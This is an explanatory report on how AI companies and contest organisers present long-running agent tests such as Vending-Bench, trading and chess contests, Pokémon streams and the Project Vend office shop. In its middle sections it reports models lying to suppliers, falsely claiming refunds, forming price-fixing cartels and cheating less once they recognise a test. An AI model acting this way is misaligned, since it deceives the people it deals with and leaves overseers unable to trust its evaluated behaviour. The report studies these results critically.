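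A funding rule doesn't prevent personal ties between evaluators and AI companies. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluation groups share staff, board members and donors from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

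METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated the people one audits would generally count as a conflict of interest. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to testing models. Those former employees do have relevant expertise, but an evaluator can hire them and still keep them off cases that involve a spouse or a recent employer. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

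The AI Village has close ties to its donors. Becker disclosed a friendship with two of Sage's founders, and Kokotajlo both gave money to the project and helped conceive it. Both may therefore judge it generously, though neither tie gives a developer any say over what AI Digest publishes.

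## Agent results in model launches

A developer usually publishes a new model's system card alongside a launch post, a much shorter web page that presents the model's best results to customers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, ran to 150 pages, and dave.engineer's blog post *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) remarked that the marketing covered only a small part of the material. A long agent test can go into both documents because it produces a number that suits a chart, along with thousands of messages that may be harder to present that way. Vending-Bench, a simulation developed alongside Andon Labs' real shops, has appeared in both.

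### Rules and scores

Andon Labs released a second version of the simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025, after learning from its office machines what the original lacked. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, and the agent is told that nothing else counts.

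Averaging across runs matters because the same model can do well in one run and badly in the next. In the original *Vending-Bench* paper (2025), Backlund and Petersson found that agents often got worse over time even though each step was very simple.

Andon Labs' leaderboard and posts, together with 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from 15 November, give these scores for selected models:

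| Model | Developer | Average final balance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | $5,478.16 | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,017.59 | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,181.87 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,514.70 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | September 2026 |
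| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484.21 | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628.48 (12th place) | November 2026 |

Opus 4.6 held the record in February and had fallen to eighth by September. Luck can also have a large effect on a score based on five runs. Claude Opus 5 leads the older Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181 for the two scores, so nobody can tell from these scores which model is better at running a shop.

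### What a developer can choose before the launch

The system card Anthropic published with Opus 4.6 included Andon Labs' findings on the model, so Andon Labs must have tested it before release, with access that only Anthropic could grant. A developer in that position sees its score before the public does and can decide whether to mention it in the launch post.

A developer can also influence its model's score through the choice of settings. Many models let users choose how much effort the model spends on a task. In a changelog to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the level at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench from "max effort" to "high effort". Reporting the best level is a fair way to show what a model can do, but a customer who uses another level may get worse results.

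Even the choice of hosting company can affect a model's score. Andon Labs first tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, through another provider's service, then reran the test through Moonshot's own. The news site Aigazine reported that the score rose enough to make it the best open model on the test. The rerun was probably fairer to the model. But developers have little reason to look for faults in the set-up unless a score disappoints them, so such corrections will tend to raise scores.

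The choice of metric can also change which model ranks first. Andon Labs' leaderboard lets readers switch from the ordinary average to the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five runs' balances. Suppose one model ends four runs with $2,000 and the fifth with $22,000, while another ends every run with $5,000. The first model has the higher ordinary average, $6,000 to $5,000, but the second has the higher geometric mean, $5,000 to about $3,230. A shop owner would probably prefer the second, steadier model, because they can't run the same year five times and average the results.

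Accounting for price gives a third ranking. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earned 93% as much. No version of the balance shows a buyer how the agent made its money. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper about a rival vending benchmark, says that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and lists several newer tests that also track individual skills or trace profits and losses to particular actions.

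### How the launch posts used the score

xAI put the original Vending-Bench in its launch post for Grok 4 in July 2025. Grok 4 had an average net worth of $4,694, against $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for a human. The human figure came from one person's single attempt. Andon Labs has since estimated that a good strategy in the second version would earn about $63,000, based on $206 a day for 302 days, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats the estimate. The two versions have different rules, so the figures don't belong on one scale. Still, a reader who saw Grok 4 beat a human more than fivefold got a very different impression from one who sees Gemini 4 Carbon earn about a quarter of the human estimate.

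Google used the second version as soon as it came out. Its November 2025 launch post for Gemini 3 Pro cited the model's first place on the leaderboard as evidence that it could plan over a long period without drifting off task. Six days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 and accurately told customers that it earned 29% more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the new model's $4,967 was also 9% less than Gemini 3 Pro's balance, and that comparison mattered more to a customer choosing between the two companies.

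Opus 4.6 took the record in February 2026 with a balance 46% higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Anthropic again compared the new model with its own previous one, which Opus 4.6 had beaten by $3,050.53. Anthropic presented the result as a measure of "long-term coherence", the ability to keep working sensibly towards a goal. Andon Labs designed the test to measure this, but bargaining skill and willingness to bluff also affect the balance.

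On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Sam Altman posted about the model's win over Claude Opus 4.7 in the competitive version of the simulation. The post is OpenAI's best-known use of the test. The win was appealing partly on moral grounds, because GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). OpenAI kept this advantage for five months, until Andon Labs reported in September that GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers.

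By late 2026, long-running work had become a selling point in its own right. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, advertised "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities", and the model's ranking above GPT-6 Astra in November is consistent with that description. OpenAI promoted Astra with a test of everyday computer use, in which it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes professional documents, coding and lower costs. Anthropic promotes Claude Opus 5.5 for its "intelligence and reliability" in coding and office work and refers customers to the system card for safety results. On Vending-Bench, Opus 5.5 earned 17% less than Opus 5.

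### Profit in one document and misconduct in the other

The clearest difference between a launch post and a system card concerns Opus 4.6. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that the model's gains in intelligence did "not come at the cost of safety". It cited an automated audit in which the model showed low rates of deception and other bad behaviour, and it judged the model as well aligned as Opus 4.5. The post's safety section did not mention the model's behaviour in the vending simulation.

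Anthropic covered that on page 120 of the system card, under external testing. According to the passage Inc. quoted, Andon Labs found the model "highly motivated to win" and more prone to concerning actions than earlier models. The newsletter item *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reported the record balance alongside the model's false claim to have refunded a customer, its attempt to coordinate prices and its lies to suppliers.

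Anthropic's two statements can both be true, because an audit covers many kinds of situation, and a model can behave well in nearly all of them and still cheat when its instructions reward only money. But the launch post showed customers the profit from one test and the good behaviour from another. A company that wants an agent to buy its inventory needs to know how the agent behaved while earning the $8,017.59, and an average across unrelated situations is a poor substitute for that.

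Anthropic linked the system card from the launch post, and Andon Labs published its own report within days, so the results were not concealed. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from the fan site Claude World, noted that Anthropic's alignment team had given feedback on the findings. Andon Labs also gained from the arrangement. According to Latent Space, it was the only outside tester with its own section in the later system card for Mythos Preview.

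Companies can also use system cards to explain bad scores that they have no reason to feature in launch posts. Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic discussed the reasons in the system card, including the model's weakness against agents that tried to exploit it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model as worse at business but better aligned, since the testers found no deception and fewer price cartels. Honesty does not necessarily reduce earnings, since GPT-6 Astra later earned nearly twice as much as Opus 4.6 and Andon Labs found no lies from it.

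The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no "new" concerning alignment properties, just after comparing the model with Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 had already formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of another business simulation. Opus 5 also joined cartels, but this was arguably not new, so the summary could be accurate and still obscure the behavior.

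### When the model knows the test

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, recognized Vending-Bench as a test. According to 新智元, it recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price changes. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thought risk aversion explained only part of the poor score.

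A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make it look better as well as worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice called it very tentative.

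Anthropic publishes measurements of this evaluation awareness. It found that Mythos 5.2, a related model, treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without an estimate of that effect, a customer can't tell how much to trust a good safety result, or whether Fable 5.2 would run a real shop better than it ran the simulated one.

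### How the story changes in the press

Some reporters made mistakes that changed the meaning of a result. Inc. put Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3 Pro at nearly 38%, although the balances in the same sentence give 46%. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* wrongly described Anthropic as a co-designer of the simulation, which makes an outside test look like the company's own. The error probably came from confusing the simulation with the office shop.

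News reports in the summer of 2026 confused two of Claude Opus 5's results. It averaged $11,182 playing alone. In a separate contest on 24 July, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. The Japanese aggregator TechFeed explained this correctly, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times both attributed the $11,182 to the contest, making Opus 5 appear to be the winner. Readers could easily conclude that collusion had won the contest, but the actual winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, had undercut its own minimum price.

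Futurism, TechRadar and Inc. all wrote about Opus 4.6's price-fixing or broken promises, which the launch post left out, so people who read the news may have learned more about the model's conduct than people who read only the post. However, a result that appears in more than one place may come from a single measurement. Epoch AI takes its Vending-Bench results from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so finding the same score on both sites does not confirm it.

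### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

The Pokémon streams of 2025 had no common set-up, unlike Vending-Bench, which gives every model the same simulated shop. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and began streaming its attempt at *Pokémon Red* the next day. The launch material included a chart of progress in the game, in which a player collects eight badges by winning important battles. An older Claude model had failed to leave the starting house, while the new one had won three badges.

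Claude saw screenshots of the game and some facts from the game's memory, and it could keep notes and use a tool to walk to a nearby spot. It often misread the screenshots and spent days lost in a single cave. Joel Zhang, an engineer with no connection to Google, then built a different scaffold for Gemini 2.5 Pro and streamed it playing *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game. Zhang's scaffold gave Gemini a text map of the places it had explored and helper agents it could call on to plan routes and solve puzzles.

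The badge counts therefore compared two models that had different maps. When Gemini won its fifth badge in April, Logan Kilpatrick of Google posted that the next best model had only three, though he added that the other model used a different harness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, celebrated publicly when Gemini finished the game in early May. Zhang had asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark or compare it directly with Claude's.

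Pichai's post mentioned only the victory, but Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 later showed how much the set-up could matter. The first complete run took 813 hours, during which Zhang was still changing the scaffold. A second run with the finished scaffold took about 406 hours. Google also reported that the model seemed to panic when its Pokémon were close to fainting, and reasoned worse as a result.

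Anthropic mostly used the game to compare one Claude model with the next, which was fairer because the scaffold stayed broadly similar. Its launch post for Claude Opus 4 that May cited a navigation guide the model had written for itself during play as evidence of better memory. The guide illustrated note-taking well, but an example chosen by the developer can't show how often the notes were useful.

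The same dispute arose again in September 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organiser's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher score, according to EconoTimes. Willison explained that the adapted scaffold let the model keep its earlier reasoning between requests. It was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000. OpenAI's customers can use such features, so the higher score may be closer to the performance they will get. It would be misleading only if compared with a rival's score from the standard scaffold.

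### A compiler and a browser

Long coding runs produce software that outsiders can inspect. On the day it launched Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Sixteen Claude agents had written its roughly 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who ran the project, disclosed that it relied on an existing compiler for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs and that the programs it produced were slow.

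Readers tried the compiler at once. One of the first complaints on the project's page was that on some computers it couldn't compile the simple "Hello world" program because it didn't find standard files. Another developer used it to compile the database SQLite and got a program that worked but ran hundreds of times slower than the usual version. These findings mostly agreed with Carlini's own caveats but were much more concrete.

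Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fared worse in January. It announced that hundreds of agents had spent about a week building a web browser from scratch, producing more than a million lines of code. Outside programmers found that the published version didn't compile and that it used existing components for work such as reading web pages. Cursor then fixed the build, and people who tried the browser found that it displayed simple pages with obvious faults. That was still a remarkable week's work for software agents, but the line count was a poor measure of how well the browser worked.

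Both companies took a risk by publishing the code, and critics needed only hours or days to test their claims. A customer who doubts a Vending-Bench score can read the rules and some extracts from the conversations, but can't inspect a finished shop the way critics could inspect the code.

### The case for putting agent tests in launches

A business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised for a month learns little from a ten-minute test. Vending-Bench addresses a real problem, because an agent that handles each order competently may still forget last week's delivery. If developers stopped quoting results from such tests, launch posts would probably rely more on praise from selected customers, which is harder to compare and impossible to reproduce.

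An outside tester also publishes results that a developer would leave out. Andon Labs reported that Opus 5.5 made less money than its predecessor and that Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. Launch posts help make this possible, because a developer that boasts about a score draws attention to a leaderboard where its next model may do badly.

The test also has a safety purpose. Andon Labs created it as one of several tests of dangerous capabilities, to find out when AI could gather money and other resources on its own (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*). A rising score is therefore good news for a shop owner but a possible warning for a safety researcher, so it belongs in both documents. The launch post would serve buyers better if it reported how the model behaved in the same sentence as its balance.

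Buyers should also be careful about assuming that simulated profits will carry over to real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test, models think up their own businesses and run them for real customers. The businesses listed include one that prints funeral programmes, which had made two sales and lost $503, and a Santa-themed one that had made four sales and lost $177. These early losses don't show that the agents will fail.

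## Public contests between rival models

A developer decides which results go into its launch post, but it can't stop others from entering its model in a public contest and publishing the full ranking. Rankings make news easily because every contest has a winner and a loser. After OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 at chess in August 2025, The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses to Sam Altman’s OpenAI in AI chess tournament* (2025) treated the match as a contest between two famous businessmen. The organiser gets an audience whoever wins, and may benefit even if every model does badly.

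| | Alpha Arena, first season | Game Arena chess | Vending-Bench Arena, July 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Nof1 | Kaggle, which Google owns | Andon Labs |
| Task | Trade six cryptocurrencies for 17 days | Play chess over three days | Run competing vending machines for a simulated year |
| Stakes | $10,000 of real money per model | A place in a public ranking | Simulated money |
| Entrants | Six models | Eight models, two of them Google's | Three models |
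| Winner | Qwen3-Max, up 22.3% | o3, 4–0 in the final | GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $7,400 |
| Organiser's related business | Plans to sell trading agents | Sells its own models | Tests models for developers and offers a platform for AI-run businesses |

### Six models trade cryptocurrency

In Alpha Arena's first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, the models traded perpetual futures. These contracts follow the price of a cryptocurrency, never expire, and let traders bet on a fall as well as a rise. The models could also use leverage of up to 20 times, which multiplies both gains and losses.

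Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the procedure. Every two or three minutes, the scaffold sent each model recent prices, some statistical indicators and the state of its account. The model could buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position. When it opened one, it had to state a profit target, a price at which it would exit to limit losses, and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. It received no news and no record of its earlier decisions. All six models got the same prompts and data, and all but Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the winner, ran at their highest reasoning setting.

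In the Alpha Arena trading contest, Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%. The dollar amounts in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* match these results. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) gives different balances for the four losing models and ranks Gemini above Grok, but its top three and last place are the same. Together, the six accounts lost about 28% of their $60,000. Qwen made 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and paid fees on each.

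Nof1 doesn't mention asking the developers for permission in its account of the contest. It didn't need permission, since anyone can pay to use these models or download the open ones. The developers also had no chance to tune their entries, because Nof1 ran each model as sold. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, congratulated the Qwen team and excused the losers, saying Nof1 had deliberately made the task difficult by giving the models only series of numbers, which language models handle badly. The Chinese outlet Jiemian presented the result as a contest between countries in its article *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.

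### How much of a win is luck

Suppose six traders have no skill. Their returns over a season are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 30%, so about two thirds of results fall between −30% and +30%. A gain of 22% is 22/30, or 0.733, standard deviations above the average. Each trader has a 0.7683 probability of staying below that. The probability that all six do is 0.7683⁶, or about 0.206, so there is about a 79% chance that the best of them gains more than 22%.

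The real returns had a similar spread, with a standard deviation of about 34%, but the other assumptions probably exaggerate the role of luck. The models traded the same six coins, so their returns weren't independent. If all six had made identical trades, the chance of the winner gaining at least 22% would have been 23%, the same as for a single trader. Fees also make the average trader lose money. If a trader without skill should expect to lose 28%, as these models did on average, the chance of a winner with a 22% gain falls to about one in four, which still makes Qwen's win weak evidence of skill.

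magnusross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, checked this another way, by simulating random trades in the same coins with similar leverage and frequency. In late October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. Random trading did as well as the better of them in about 10% of simulations. That figure is for one random trader, and with six independent ones, the chance that at least one does so well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. A few days later the market turned and most of the gains disappeared.

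Telling skill from luck would take many seasons. Suppose somebody picks a model in advance, and its true average return is 22% a season, with the same standard deviation of 30%. After *n* seasons, its measured average has a standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one) of 30/√*n* percentage points. A common rule is to accept an average as real if it is at least two standard errors above zero. After eight seasons, two standard errors are about 21 percentage points, so the model would pass about half the time. It would need about 15 seasons for an 80% chance of passing. If its true average were 10%, still an enormous gain for 17 days of trading, it would need 36 seasons for a 50% chance and about 73 for an 80% chance. Seventy-three seasons would last more than three years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

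The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 market contests between AI models. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Looking only at the winners would therefore give a misleading impression of how well AI models trade.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a partial retest of Alpha Arena, in which ten models traded currencies, metals and a stock index for six weeks from April, each with $100,000. Qwen came first again, with a gain of 9.9%. DeepSeek, second in Alpha Arena, came last with a loss of 15.1%. The model versions and markets differed from Alpha Arena's, and the school warned against reading the result as a measure of long-term ability. If luck alone decided the order, Qwen would have had a one in ten chance of winning, so its second win is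 only mild evidence that Alibaba's models trade well. The school also has a reputation to build, and its press release ends with its positions in international research rankings.

### The mystery model

Nof1 held another round, "Season 1.5", from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that tracked American technology stocks. Each model had four $10,000 accounts with different rules: one had no special constraint, one imposed strict limits on losses, one showed the model its rivals' standings, and one allowed much more leverage. Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and the combined $320,000 lost about a third of its value.

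One entrant appeared without a name. Around the time the contest ended, Çelebi (2025) reported in *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks* that it was Grok 4.20, which xAI had not yet released. xAI presumably agreed to the entry, because Nof1 could hardly have run an unreleased model without the company's help. In the first season, developers had no say in whether the public would learn that their models had lost, but a developer with an anonymous entrant can wait for the result, then claim the model if it wins or say nothing if it loses. There is no evidence that xAI would have kept quiet about a loss.

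Grok 4.20 won the contest. Sina reported that it gained 34.59% in the account that showed it the other models' standings and 12.11% across all four of its accounts. It made 158 trades in its best account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. One round is not enough to tell whether seeing its rivals' standings made Grok trade less often.

Retellings made the result sound more impressive. Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*, relied on a post on X and wrote that Grok was reportedly the only model to finish in profit. The same post listed Grok variants in four of the top six places. Six accounts made money, so two of them must have belonged to other models, and the claim can be true only if each model's four accounts are combined. Musk shared the post and joked that he could now see a way to pay for all xAI's graphics chips. The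 gain was 12.11% on $40,000, or $4,844, which is less than the price of one top graphics chip.

### What Nof1 gains when the models lose

Azhang told Bloomberg that language models can't make money by themselves and need a sophisticated harness and data platform "to even give them a chance". Nof1 intends to sell a very similar product. ThinkAdvisor reports that the company's main business is a system that ordinary investors can use to build their own trading agents.

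In May 2026 Nof1 raised $15 million, including $3 million from SUI Group. In its announcement, SUI Group reported more than 50 million social media views of the experiments and cited the small number of profitable accounts as support for Nof1's central belief that today's leading models need purpose-built training and infrastructure to trade well. The losses of GPT-5 and Gemini therefore helped Nof1 raise money. Profits might have helped too, since a platform for trading agents is easier to sell if agents are known to make money.

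Nof1 had doubts before the results were in. While the first season was still running, it wrote that it didn't expect any of the models to do well and that early successes might be luck. The poor median results in the other contests also support its conclusion, but they don't show that Nof1's own system will do better. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, said that the same agents should perform better inside a top hedge fund, with its research and faster trading. That would support the general point about infrastructure, but it would still be unclear whether a small investor can buy enough of it from a startup.

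Nof1 plans to develop its own models for Season 2. The season had not started by late November 2026, although the company had called its plans nearly final a year earlier. If Nof1's models compete against the others, the company will be both organiser and contestant, the arrangement Kasparov complained about after losing to Deep Blue, and a win would advertise its own product. Outsiders could check the trades if Nof1 uses a public blockchain again, but they would also need to know whether every entrant got the same data and tools.

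### Chess on a Google site

Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science competitions, held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose models from 5 to 7 August 2025. Hikaru Nakamura and Magnus Carlsen, two of the world's best players, were among the commentators. The entrants were o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (Chessdom, 2025). The models received the position as text, couldn't use a chess program and had no help checking whether a move was legal.

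Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 won the tournament with 4–0 victories over Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro took third place by beating o4-mini 3.5–0.5.

Google had an interest in the result because two of its models were playing on its own site. It also selected the exhibition matches from a larger set, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. But neither Google model reached the final, and the company had announced beforehand that the official ranking would come from a separate contest. Every pair of models played more than 40 matches in that contest, mostly off camera.

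This reduced the role of luck more than a trading contest easily can, because chess games are simple to repeat. In the larger contest, o3 received an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 received 1395. Under the usual rating formula, a 291-point lead gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−291/400)), or about 84%. If o3 won 84% of its games against Grok and never drew, it would win four in a row about half the time. The 4–0 final therefore exaggerated the gap somewhat, but the stronger model won. Both ratings are at amateur level, and the best specialised chess program is rated above 3700.

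Two outlets give different impressions of when Musk said xAI had put "almost no effort" into chess. In The Annapurna Express' *OpenAI defeats Musk's Grok in AI chess showdown*, which summarises a Reuters report, the comment reads like an admission after a loss. According to ITC.ua, Musk wrote it before the final, while Grok was the favourite, and called Grok's success a side effect. The timing affects whether the comment comes across as a boast or an excuse. If the comment is true, Grok's result gives customers better evidence of the model's general ability than a specially trained entry's result would have.

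### Vending machines on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs lets several models run simulated vending machines in the same place and compete for the same customers. In the summer 2026 contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the agents could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times reported that the agents began to coordinate prices once they learned their machines would share a busy San Francisco street.

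A model's score in such a contest depends on its rivals. Opus 5 finished with about 37% less against the other two models than it averaged when it ran its machine alone. GPT-5.6 Sol won after undercutting the minimum price it had proposed, but the same tactic might have earned nothing against a rival that ignored the proposal. The ranking shows which of these three models did best against the other two, so a shopkeeper with different competitors can't rely on it to choose which model to buy.

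Andon Labs decides which models to enter, and it has business ties to OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, all of which host its machines. A ranking that pleases one of these companies is likely to annoy another, so Andon Labs has less reason to favour any of them than if it had a single customer. The developers can still publicise only the rounds they like, as Altman did with GPT-5.5's win over Claude Opus 4.7.

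### Whether anyone can hide a loss

Public contests seem to remove the suspicion that companies run many trials and publish the best, at least for developers whose models are entered by name. All the models start together under the same rules, and spectators can follow the score as it changes. Anyone could check Alpha Arena's first-season trades on a public blockchain. OpenAI couldn't withdraw GPT-5 while its account was shrinking, whereas IBM could retire Deep Blue after its first match win.

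Organisers of public contests can run trials before the public start. Nof1 ran several, and the models' rankings varied between them. In early runs the models traded so often that fees dominated their results, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades and allowed leverage. Several models also misread prices listed from newest to oldest, until Nof1 reversed the order. These changes were sensible, but Nof1 found that even trivial changes in wording could alter how a model traded, so an organiser that settles on one prompt may unknowingly favour one model. Drug trials that compare rival products raise a similar problem when the sponsor chooses the doses.

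There is no sign that Nof1 looked for a prompt that would favour Qwen, but it could have removed the doubt by publishing all its trial runs or by running several prompts side by side, as Azhang promised to do next. Secrecy about the trial runs mattered more because the betting site Polymarket took bets on Alpha Arena's biggest winner and loser, and anyone who had seen those runs would have had an advantage.

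A public loss also does limited damage if the developer can point to another ranking. Most large developers can find one that they lead, given enough contests and enough ways to narrow the field. Alibaba Cloud advertised that a preview of Qwen3.5-Max had scored 1464 in LMArena's ranking by public vote, which placed Alibaba among the top five companies worldwide and first in China.

Public trading contests may be missing the traders with the best results. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that outsiders who find a profitable method will soon learn that it pays better than attention on social media. A trader whose agent reliably makes money also has a strong reason to keep it private, since rivals could copy its trades. Agents used privately may therefore perform better than the poor public results suggest.

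## Funny failure stories and a developer's reputation

OpenAI couldn't stop Nof1 from publishing GPT-5's trading losses. Anthropic chose to publish its own agent's losses, joked about them, and then invited a national newspaper to test the agent. Companies rarely publicize their products' mistakes, so what could Anthropic gain from doing so?

### The cubes and the blazer

The two best-known stories from Project Vend, the office shop that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, date from its first phase. One began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Others wanted cubes too, and the agent, Claudius, started selling what it called "specialty metal items" for less than it had paid for them. Willison wondered who could resist trying to get a free tungsten cube out of a vending machine.

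The other story began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, in a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff explained that the whole thing was a joke.

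Anthropic also drew serious lessons from the episode, though they are harder to retell than the detail about the blazer. It admitted that it didn't know what had triggered the confusion. It warned that such behaviour could distress an agent's customers and colleagues, and that many agents built on similar models might go wrong for the same reasons.

### Three weeks at The Wall Street Journal

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were trying less often to trick Claudius, and Anthropic thought the novelty might be wearing off. It wanted new testers in a place it didn't control. In mid-November it invited The Wall Street Journal's newsroom to be the first outsiders to try the shop. The columnist Joanna Stern agreed, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished her account of what happened.

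Andon Labs set up a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touchscreen for payment. It had no sensors or locks, so Stern stocked it and logged its contents by hand. The trial lasted three weeks and used two versions of the agent. The first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was strict while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it. After nearly 70 journalists joined the chat, it cut all its prices to zero and gave away a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, which the newsroom kept. This put the agent more than $1,000 in the red. The second version took over after a week and used the newer Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent, Seymour Cash. It refused to lower prices for a while, but eventually everything was free again, and Andon Labs ended the trial.

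The agent's exact loss is unclear. Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, reported a starting balance of $1,000 and a final debt of about $1,000, which would make the loss about $2,000. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* gives a much lower figure. Stern's phrase "in the red" is ambiguous. The journalists returned the PlayStation, so a refund may account for part of the difference.

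Wilkins also reported that a person had to approve Claudius's orders at first, and that Claudius could later spend up to $80 at a time on its own. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so somebody probably approved the trial's most famous purchase. Allowing it was fair, since people learn little from a stress test if supervisors block every bad decision. But an owner trying to save money would have stopped the order, so such an agent would probably cost a real business less than the trial suggests.

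Anthropic's report on phase two, which covered the profits, came out on 18 December, the same day as the Journal's story about the losses. The report linked to the story, which Toohey (2025) summarised that day in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*. Anthropic and the newspaper presumably agreed on the date, as companies and reporters often do when a reporter gets early access.

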